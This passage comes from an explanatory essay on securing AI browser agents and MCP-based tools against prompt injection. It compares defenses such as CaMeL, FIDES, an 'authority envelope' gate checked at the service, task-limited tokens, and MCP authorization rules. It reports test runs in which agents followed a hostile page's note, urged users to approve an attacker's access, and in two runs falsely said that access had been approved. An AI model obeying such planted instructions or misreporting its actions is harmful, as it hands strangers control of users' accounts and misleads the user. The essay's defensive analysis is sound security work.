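2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the order page and extracts the address.
3. The interpreter runs the program and passes the address along without showing it to the first model. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against security policies before each action.

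An instruction hidden on the order page can reach only the second model, which cannot act on it. The page might still make that model return a false address, which could send the shoes to the wrong place. But it can't add a step that opens the user's email, because the program was complete before either model read the page. Tymshare's programmers could specify which authority each line of the compiler should use, and CaMeL makes this possible again by turning the user's request into lines of code.

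On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable if it stops a whole class of attacks. However, the guarantees depend on how well someone writes the policies. If a policy lets any data from the shop go to the courier, CaMeL will allow the phone number as well as the address.

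CaMeL's approach would probably reduce task completion more in a browser than in AgentDojo. AgentDojo gives agents tools with fixed purposes, such as sending an email, so a model can plan a task before it sees any data. On an unfamiliar website, an agent usually has to look at the page to find out which buttons exist. When Lee and colleagues added a looser version of the approach to BrowserOS, the share of tasks it completed fell proportionally further than CaMeL's did. Google's critic, which judges actions without seeing raw web content, also draws partly on CaMeL, according to Parker, but the planning model in Chrome still reads the pages.

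*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data by how much the system trusts its source and by who may see it. Once untrusted text enters the model's context, policies can forbid actions such as sending a message. To keep the agent useful, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.

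The model can pass a variable to another tool without looking inside, which is enough to move an address from one form to another. When it needs to know something about the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools and can answer only in a restricted format. For example, it might ask whether an email mentions a refund and receive only "yes" or "no". The email's author could still cause a wrong answer but could not insert a new instruction. Because FIDES controls what enters the context, it can calculate the labels with ordinary code, whereas SOPGuard has to ask a model where rewritten text came from.

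Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes a broad range of AgentDojo tasks while enforcing its policies. Tasks are difficult when untrusted text has to determine what the agent does next. Moving an address is easy because the user has specified every step. But when a user asks an agent to complete the setup tasks listed in a guide, as in Hossen's second scenario, the steps are in the guide. The agent then has to either give the guide's author some influence over what happens or ask the user to approve each step.

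## Checking the request at the service that receives it

A service can still refuse a request that the model, the agent and the browser have all let through. Hossen argues that the check belongs at the service, because the user's authority and the target chosen by the page arrive there together. When a misled agent approves a stranger's application, the service receives the user's session cookie along with the approval. The service already checks the cookie, and Hossen would have it also check whether the user asked for that application to have access.

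The service is well placed to check the request because it has its own record of which application wants access to which account, whereas a browser has to work that out from the page. The attack ends in the same request however the hostile page persuaded the agent, so the page's wording doesn't matter. Tymshare's operating system was in a similar position, but it couldn't tell who had chosen the file name. Hossen's design gives the service the missing information in advance.

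### The authority envelope gate

Hossen calls the set of approvals that a task authorizes its "authority envelope". For an application that wants access to an account, an entry names the application, the account and the permissions. For a webhook, it is the web address that will receive the data. The gate works in four steps:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the service receives the task's envelope before the agent opens any page.
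2. The agent works as usual. Its prompt doesn't mention the gate.
3. When an approval or registration arrives, the service works out its details from the request and from its own records.
4. The service completes the request only if those details match the envelope. Otherwise it returns an error page.

A request for a summary has an empty envelope, so the service refuses every approval. The envelope is also empty when a user asks the agent to finish the setup tasks in a guide, because the user has not named an address. If the user asks the agent to register a particular address, the envelope contains only that address.

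Web page content cannot add anything to the envelope. The gate only compares values, so unlike SOPGuard, it never relies on a model's judgment.

### Results with the gate

| Test with the gate on | Runs | Runs in which the agent sent the request | Runs in which the service completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| The user had asked for the action | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| The user had named a different account, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
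| The user had named a different account, GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The agents followed the attacker's note just as they had in the undefended runs. They often tried again after a refusal, so the 70 attack runs produced 103 requests, and the service rejected all of them.

Those rejections were almost guaranteed because the envelope was empty in every attack and the test server had no other way to grant access. Only a programming error could have let a request through. The more useful finding is that the protection did not depend on whether the model followed the note.

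The 73 authorized runs were also an easy test. In 40 of them, the test's configuration supplied the correct envelope. In the other 33, a simple program extracted it from the user's request, using patterns Hossen had written for the experiment's two forms of request.

The test with two accounts shows why the envelope has to name the account as well as the application. An envelope that named only the application would have let Claude Haiku 4.5 approve access to an account the user had not chosen.

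A refusal did not end the attack. In 49 of the 53 gated runs with a consent screen, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access, usually in the attacker's own words. In two others, it falsely said that the access had been approved. None of the answers mentioned that the note's request was outside the task. A gate that applies only to agents would not stop a user who followed the advice and approved the access.

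Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user. A clearer refusal might also help. The error page for consent requests stated only that the review could not be completed. The webhook error page stated that the address could not be added, and every agent that received that page correctly reported the failure.

### What the gate needs

The gate works only if users name their targets. If a guide lists a legitimate webhook address, the service will refuse that address too until the user repeats the request with the address in it. Every address listed in the experiment's guides was the attacker's, so the results don't show how often this would inconvenience users.

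Something also has to turn ordinary requests into envelopes. Hossen's program returns an empty envelope for any request it doesn't recognize, which is safe but would block most real approvals. A language model could handle more requests but would sometimes misinterpret them. Gallo's *C*₀ has the same problem, but the problem is narrower here because the envelope has to cover only a few kinds of action. The envelope should also name the permissions, which the test took from the application's own request. Otherwise, an application the user had approved for reading a calendar could also request permission to delete events.

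The envelope must then reach the service through a channel that web pages can't influence. The test server received it directly. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both ends and could build such a channel now, but an outside service would need a shared standard. A webhook request contains the full address, so the user's browser could make that comparison without the service's help, but for a consent screen, the gate needs the service's record of the pending request.

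The service has to apply the same check to every action with an equivalent effect. If a mail service checked new applications but not forwarding rules, an attacker could still read the user's mail through a forwarding rule, much like the filter in the 2007 Gmail flaw.

Even then, the gate controls only whether access is granted and doesn't track data the agent has already read. In Brave's attack on Comet, Reddit received an ordinary comment from a signed-in user, and it could not have learned from a list of permitted applications that the text contained a password from Gmail.

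### How a service can recognize an agent

If the gate applied to every session, people could approve only what they had announced beforehand. The service therefore needs to know when an agent is acting, but a browser agent's requests look like its user's.

It can be difficult for a service to tell an agent's requests from its user's, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity's Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A federal appeals court overturned the injunction in August, finding that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing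 Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place in September.

Companies that make agents have a reason not to label them, because a service can use the label to block an agent as well as to protect users when the agent is misled. But the court left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, which could require agents to identify themselves.

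Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has proposed that agents sign their requests cryptographically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes a browser that already does this, so a website can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT. An early draft standard, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), requires the signature to cover the website's host name, the times when the signature was created and expires, an identifier for the signing key, and a fixed tag. Such a signature identifies the agent's operator but doesn't show the service what the user asked for.

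Tying a session to one device doesn't help a service recognize an agent either, because a browser agent is already on that device. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* describes a way to keep a thief from using a stolen session on another computer, but it warns that other programs running as the user on the original device will probably still be able to use the session's key. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) mentions that Chrome has begun testing a cryptographic way to prove that a session belongs to a human. To distinguish agents from users, that proof would have to lapse whenever an agent took over the browser.

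### Credentials limited to one task

The gate checks a few actions but leaves the agent with the user's whole session. The agent could instead get a token that works only for the task, such as one that only allows reading a single file. This is closer to Hardy's capabilities. The service doesn't have to detect whether a request comes from an agent, because the token limits what the request can do.

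Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested tokens limited to the task in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with five small open models. After a model had processed hostile text and produced a request, the test software submitted that same request with a broad token and with the limited tokens, restoring the data before each attempt. A difference in the outcome therefore could not come from a change in the model's output.

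Harmful actions succeeded in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions with the broad token, depending on the model, and in none with the limited tokens. Across the five models, 2,054 of the chosen actions fell outside the task, but only 1,649 of them succeeded even with the broad token. Counting all 2,054 as stopped by the limited tokens would overstate the tokens' benefit by about a quarter.

As with Hossen's gate, the zero follows almost directly from the design, because the permitted actions for each task were written in advance and reviewed. Hagverdiyev also ran six AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad access and in none of 24 with limited access. The agents completed their tasks in only 5 of the broad-access runs and 6 of the limited-access runs, and in 9 of 24 runs without an attack, so this test is too weak to show whether the limits obstruct useful work.

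Choosing the limits is harder for real tasks, because agents often discover what they need along the way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that select a token's permissions by how well those permissions match the task. Cryptography can then prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it received, but it can't correct a bad initial choice. A browser agent that uses its user's cookies has no such token, so websites would first have to offer limited sessions.

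### Asking the user to sign in again

Services can also ask the user to sign in again before a sensitive action. They can do this today, without an envelope and without knowing whether an agent is acting. Hossen's experiment did not test how well this works.

A sign-in code sent by email gives little protection from an agent that can open the mailbox, as Brave's attack on Comet showed. A passkey, which is a secret key usually kept on the user's device, is stronger because the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN that an agent normally can't supply.

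A passkey can show that a person was present, but not that they understood what they were approving. Many users would probably sign in and approve access if an assistant advised them to. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. The agent can't substitute another action after the user approves, but the user still has to read the description and notice any problem.

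### Services that check agents' requests

Visa Intelligent Commerce, a payment system for agents, is the deployed system most similar to Hossen's gate. An agent's provider must register with Visa to use it, and Visa checks the agent's signature when the agent requests payment details. The user normally has to set up a passkey before the agent can create a purchase instruction, and Visa uses the passkey to authenticate the instruction.

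Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of an instruction to buy a certain pair of shoes for no more than $100. A Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* said that Visa loads the user's instruction into its network and sends the transaction to the user's bank only "if everything matches". Visa's system combines a registered agent, a trusted channel for the user's limits and a renewed sign-in.

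Visa can insist on all this because the agent needs payment details from Visa to complete the purchase. The check probably doesn't apply when an agent presses a shop's own purchase button and the shop charges a card on file. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a version in which the customer also chooses from a list of products before the agent pays, which gives a hostile page less influence over what the agent buys. The guide labels the passkey service a pilot. Visa's descriptions don't include test results, so it is unclear how often the check stops a bad purchase or blocks a good one.

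Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a coarser check. It marks requests that arrive through the MCP servers it runs, and customers can write rules for marked requests. For example, a company can let agents read stored files but not delete them, even when the agents use the credentials of a developer who may do both. The rule is the same for every task, so it blocks a deletion whether the instruction came from the developer or a hostile page. According to AWS, MCP servers that customers run themselves don't add the mark automatically, so customers have to program them to identify agents' requests.

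AWS also moved the permission check from its MCP server to the service that receives the request. AWS warns in its troubleshooting guide that older rules that blocked agents at the MCP server no longer work. Customers who relied on those rules have to write new ones.

*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system that, before allowing an agent to carry out a protected inventory action, checks who is calling, which tool they want to use, what the task covers and whether the agent still holds the assignment. Human approval doesn't override these checks. Such systems seem to be unusual. Surapani and colleagues, whose review covers work up to mid-2026, found few documented deployments that reliably trace each agent action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let them contest it afterward.

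## Protocols or applications: the argument over who must restore isolation

Visa can compare a purchase with the user's limits because it runs the payment network and decides which agents may use it. Most services have no such arrangement with the companies that make agents. An assistant from one company may connect to a mailbox run by a second and a project tracker run by a third. Each service can check only what their shared protocol carries.

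People who agree that agents weaken the separation between accounts disagree about who should restore it. Some want safe defaults in the protocols. Others think each application's developers must restore it, and some researchers think browser makers should. MCP now settles part of the question at the protocol level, with strict rules about who may use a token and where.

### What MCP requires of tokens

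MCP's rules for remote servers build on OAuth. When a user connects an application to an MCP server, an authorization server signs the user in and issues the application a token for its later requests.

Suppose Alice connects an assistant to a calendar server and to a recipe server that a stranger runs. If the calendar server accepted any token issued on Alice's behalf, the stranger could read her calendar with the token that the assistant sent to the recipe server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prevents this by tying each token to one server. The application must name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server must reject tokens issued for others. The protocol's June 2025 revision had already required applications to name the server (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

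Binding a token to one service works only if the authorization server supports it. A server that doesn't may ignore the service named in the request and issue a token that several services accept. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the server's response specify where the token is valid, so that the application could detect the mismatch.

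MCP also forbids servers from passing on the tokens they receive. A calendar's MCP server, for example, usually has to call the calendar company's own systems, and it must get a separate token to do so. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. With a forwarded token, an application could avoid limits the MCP server is supposed to impose, and the calendar company's records might attribute the requests to the wrong program. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to extract data.

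The July 2026 revision extended the principle to the credentials that identify the application itself. The Model Context Protocol (2026) requires an application to store these separately for each authorization server and never present one server's credentials to another.

These rules matter for an agent that holds a dozen tokens, because they keep one service from using a token meant for another. They don't affect what the agent does with the data it has fetched. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and the rules don't cover local servers, which take their credentials from the environment the application starts them in. *AIP* (2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them. Some of those servers may have had nothing private to protect, but that is unlikely to be true of them all.

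Permissions can also accumulate. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, an application should start with few permissions and request more when an action needs them. Each new request should also include the earlier permissions, so that the application doesn't lose access it needs for other work. An agent that needed permission to delete one file in the morning may therefore still be able to delete files in the afternoon, while it is reading a stranger's email.

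### Proxy servers and remembered consent

The MCP documents use the term "confused deputy" for one flaw in proxy servers. A proxy server gives many MCP applications access to an outside service, such as a file host, which treats the proxy as a single application. The user approves the proxy once, and the file host stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it doesn't ask for approval again.

The flaw appears when the proxy lets anyone register an application with it. If an attacker registers one, a user who follows the attacker's link may give that application access to their files without seeing a consent screen. The file host recognizes the proxy and finds the cookie, but nothing in the request shows that a different application is behind it.

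The proxy is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler, and MCP's remedy is to restore the missing information. The proxy must keep a list of the applications each user has approved. Before it contacts the file host for a new application, it must show the user a page with the application's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the access. That page needs defenses against request forgery and clickjacking, since an attacker could otherwise make the user's browser approve the application. MCP's maintainers have since deprecated the open form of registration the attack relies on, but they keep it for older authorization servers, so the rule still matters.

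This flaw doesn't involve a language model, and engineers can fix it with ordinary code. But the fix depends on a person reading the consent page. Hossen's browser agents readily approved a stranger's application, and might well have done the same on a proxy's consent page. According to the Model Context Protocol's roadmap, the protocol's authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time".

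### A valid token and an unwanted call

Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "triage these tickets" has a goal but no limits that software could check. Suppose Alice makes this request to an agent whose token lets it read and update tickets in her company's support system. One ticket, from a stranger, contains an instruction to close every complaint about a certain product, and the agent follows it.

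The support system checks the token. It is genuine and has not expired, the authorization server issued it for this system, and it represents Alice, who is allowed to update tickets, so the system closes the complaints.

MCP's rules have all worked, but the token proves only who is calling and which kinds of action they may take. It doesn't show that Alice wanted this call. Narrower permissions wouldn't help much, because closing tickets is an ordinary part of triage. Zhou and Zhang find the same gap in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another. Both protocols standardize how the parties identify themselves and what broad permissions they have, but other mechanisms are needed to tie authority to a particular operation.

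Passing tasks between agents widens the gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it to act instead. The second agent then treats the request as properly approved. If a user withdraws a permission halfway through a long task, a check made only at the start will miss the change, so the system must be able to interrupt agents that are already working.

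An agent can also find resources during a task that nobody could have listed in advance. A document search tool might return a folder that Alice didn't mention in her request. The agent had permission to run the search, but *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats whether it may use the results as a separate decision.

### Standards and drafts on delegation

Several standards would give the support system more information. An agent often reuses its user's token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses OAuth's existing token exchange. The agent presents its own credential with the user's token and receives a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. Another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request permission for something as specific as one payment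 of a certain amount to a certain account.

Other proposals are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. One adapts transaction tokens for agents. These tokens are short-lived, signed records of the original request that services pass along a chain of calls. The AI Agent Authentication and Authorization draft (AIMS) treats an agent as a running program with delegated authority. According to Surapani and colleagues, it emphasizes keeping information about both the user and the system for later authorization and audit.

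| Mechanism | Status | What it could add in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Standard | The agent closed the tickets on Alice's behalf |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Standard | Which tickets the agent may close, if someone has listed them |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Draft | The call is part of a task that Alice started |
| Approval on the user's own device | Standard | Alice approved the closures, if the system asked |

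Token exchange and transaction tokens would have made it much easier to find out afterward what happened, but they would not have stopped the agent, because it was acting for Alice on a task she had started.

A list of permitted tickets could have stopped the call, but if the agent's model writes the list after reading the tickets, the stranger can influence the list as easily as the call. Hossen's authority envelope avoids this because the service receives it before the agent opens any page. Rich Authorization Requests provide a format for such limits, but they would need a similar rule about when the limits are written and what information they are based on.

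For approval on the user's own device, the identity provider sends a prompt to a phone that the user registered earlier, where a browser agent normally can't press the button. But Alice would still have to notice a few wrong closures in a list of dozens.

Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so the number of drafts is weak evidence of agreement. *MCP Security Considerations*, an individual submission to the IETF from June 2026, states that MCP has no binding security requirements, but MCP's authorization rules contain dozens. The statement is closer to true for local servers, which were at the center of the most public dispute about MCP.

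### OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026 OX Security published a flaw involving running commands on a computer, not data crossing between sites. MCP's official libraries start a local server by running the command in an application's configuration, so someone who can change that configuration may be able to run programs of their choice.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists ten vulnerabilities in products built on MCP and reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live services. They also found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The company's larger figures are less informative because "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is an estimate and 150 million is a count of downloads.

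OX wanted Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the libraries so that every product built on them would inherit the fix. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes OX's researchers as arguing that "developers are not security engineers." They thought it unreasonable to expect tens of thousands of developers to find and fix the same problem separately.

Anthropic declined. It told OX that the design was "a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that reprints several companies' replies. The post also promotes its author's own security product. In another statement, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user must approve the change to the configuration file. It later advised caution with servers of this type.

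Other companies mostly agreed with Anthropic. LangChain, which makes widely used software for building agents, replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, said the user has to accept the change. Google called the problem a known issue in its command-line agent and planned no fix in the near term. Google's reply reads more like an admission that something is wrong, though the blog post counts it as the same answer.

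Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* justifies the design on the grounds that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it. It says the library that connects the application to the server "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who wants to restrict a server's privileges must do so themselves. MCP's *Security Best Practices* requires applications with one-click installation to show the full command and get the user's approval, but only recommends running the server in an isolated environment.

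The approval argument is reasonable for a programming tool on someone's own computer. OX itself reports that, of the five coding tools it names, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. The argument doesn't work for a web service that lets visitors fill in the configuration, because the visitor who approves the command doesn't own the machine that runs it.

OX's best evidence comes from Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers had restricted the commands that users could enter, as Anthropic recommends, but the researchers got around the restrictions in one step. This supports OX's claim that leaving the problem to each developer won't work. It also weakens one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted commands in the library, since a similar trick might defeat that list too.

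Another of OX's proposals is more convincing. It would require developers to turn on a "dangerous mode" before an application could start servers with commands that vary. The library can't distinguish a command written by the machine's owner from one written by a stranger, but the developer usually can, and would have to decide whether to allow such commands. Some would turn the mode on without much thought, but the requirement would protect developers who had never considered who might write the commands.

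OX also proposed that directories of MCP servers verify who made each server. Its researchers had placed a malicious test server in 9 of 11 directories. The case for shared rules is strong here because neither the protocol nor an individual application controls what a directory lists.

### What the application and the browser know

The best argument for leaving the protocol neutral is that only the application has Alice's request and the steps the agent has taken since, while an MCP server normally receives a single call. A library that can restrict how programs start still can't determine whether Alice wanted a complaint closed. MCP's maintainers divide their own work in a similar way. According to the Model Context Protocol's description of its security group, guides to hardening particular products belong with those products. SecurityWeek also distinguishes the protocol from the servers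 built on it, reporting that a new MCP specification gives attackers more to target in those servers without making the protocol itself more vulnerable.

The application's knowledge is less of an advantage than it seems, because the stranger's ticket is in the same context as Alice's request. If the application uses its model to check whether the call was intended, the ticket may influence the result. The check has to use information that the attacker couldn't change, such as a plan made before the agent read any tickets. Many developers will not build such a check unless a library makes it easy.

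MCP isn't really neutral, because it already forbids servers to pass tokens through, whatever an application's developers would prefer. Its maintainers accept mandatory rules about where credentials go, and software can check those rules without understanding the task. They objected to OX's proposals over a case where the library has no information about who wrote the command.

MCP and its libraries cannot help with a browser agent that uses ordinary web pages, because the agent clicks Gmail's own buttons instead of sending MCP requests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore want agentic browsers to adopt common rules, as browsers did for scripts. A browser tracks each page's origin, and Google's Agent Origin Sets and the research system SOPGuard both use this to restrict agents without requiring changes to websites.

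But each of those systems works in only one browser. A bank can rely on the same-origin policy because every major browser enforces it, but it can't know what separation, if any, a customer's agent maintains. Browser makers may also find it harder to agree on rules for agents than they did for scripts, because several now sell agents whose main attraction is working across sites.

### How the web dealt with request forgery

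The closest precedent is cross-site request forgery, which each website at first had to prevent on its own. The usual defense was a secret value that developers had to add to every form that changed something. The 2007 flaw in Gmail shows that even Google could miss one.

Frameworks, the shared code on which developers build websites, then took over much of the work. Ruby on Rails and Django began to generate and check the secret values automatically. In 2017 the nonprofit OWASP dropped request forgery from its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. It said that many frameworks now included defenses and that only about 5% of applications had the flaw.

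Browser defaults changed last. Chrome added support for the SameSite cookie setting in 2016, but applied it only for sites that asked for it. In 2020 Google started treating cookies without the setting as SameSite=Lax, which gave sites some protection against request forgery even if their developers didn't know about the attack. Some sign-in and payment systems depended on the old behavior, so Google let sites opt out and made a temporary exception for newly set cookies. It also paused the change for several months during the pandemic to avoid disrupting essential services. Firefox and Safari did not adopt the same default at the time.

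This history favors OX's general argument. Rails and Django were in roughly the position that MCP's libraries are in now, and their built-in defenses protected a great many sites whose developers would not have added any themselves. They did so years before Chrome changed its default. Agents change much faster than cookies did, and even for cookies that change came more than twelve years after the Gmail flaw and covered only some browsers.

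The history also shows that a default needs information the system can check. The browser could withhold a cookie because it could tell which site had started the request, whatever the reason for it. Tying a token to one recipient is a similar rule. Neither rule stops a misled agent that acts through Gmail's own interface. A default can't check whether an instruction came from Alice or from an email until some part of the system reliably records its source.

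### Amazon's external ID

AWS has dealt with a confused deputy by giving customers a safeguard they have to turn on. Suppose a company hires a vendor to monitor its cloud spending. The company creates a role, a set of permissions in its AWS account, and allows the vendor's account to use it. The role's name is not secret, so another of the vendor's customers could enter it in the vendor's settings as their own. Without the safeguard, AWS would let the vendor in because it is entitled to use the role, and the vendor would show the company's data to that other customer.

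The safeguard is called an external ID. The vendor assigns each customer a different ID and sends it whenever it acts for that customer. The company sets its role to accept only requests that carry the company's own ID. When the vendor acts for the other customer, it sends the other customer's ID, and AWS refuses the request. The ID doesn't have to be secret, because customers can't choose which one the vendor sends.

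This directly addresses Close's complaint that information disappears as requests pass from one party to the next. The vendor states which customer it is acting for, and AWS compares two values. It would also suit a company that runs agents for many customers, since an agent working for one customer could not use another's role.

However, the vendor has to assign the IDs properly, and the customer has to add the condition to the role. If either fails, every request still works, so nobody has an obvious reason to notice. The security firm Praetorian examined 90 vendors in 2020 and found that more than a third had not implemented the external ID correctly. AWS could hardly impose the check on every role, because many roles don't involve a vendor with several customers, and AWS doesn't know who a vendor's customers are.

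That is fairly strong evidence against relying on each application's developers, even when the platform gives them a good tool and clear instructions. The external ID also identifies only the customer. If a stranger's ticket misleads an agent working for Alice's company, the agent still sends the company's correct ID, and the check passes.

### Decisions by late 2026

By late 2026, the most definite decisions were in the MCP specification. Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the July revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures and from tokens sent to the wrong recipient into "non-negotiable requirements". These apply only to those who implement authorization, which is still optional.

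The Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* placed deeper work on security and authorization "on the horizon", meaning that the lead developers would support volunteers but not start the work themselves. On August 22, Soria Parra (2026) announced in *The New MCP Roadmap* that agent identity had become a priority. According to the new roadmap, many callers are now agents working while their user is away, and some start further agents that should have less authority than the agents that started them. Existing servers often still rely on access keys that users paste in and long-lived tokens.

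One planned measure, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key that the application holds, so that a thief can't use a copied token. It would not help when an agent is misled, because the agent's application holds the key. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap*, the maintainers also want to let local servers use the same connection method as remote ones, to simplify development. This might also make it easier to apply one set of security rules to both.

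Outside the project, most of what existed was advice or proposals. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January 2026. The document sorts threats to MCP into categories, including one for failures in the design of trust boundaries and privileges. The IETF agent proposals described above were still drafts.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for most private companies, requested information on how to secure AI agents. In February it published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which set no requirements but proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards such as OAuth could apply to agents. The paper's questions included how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.
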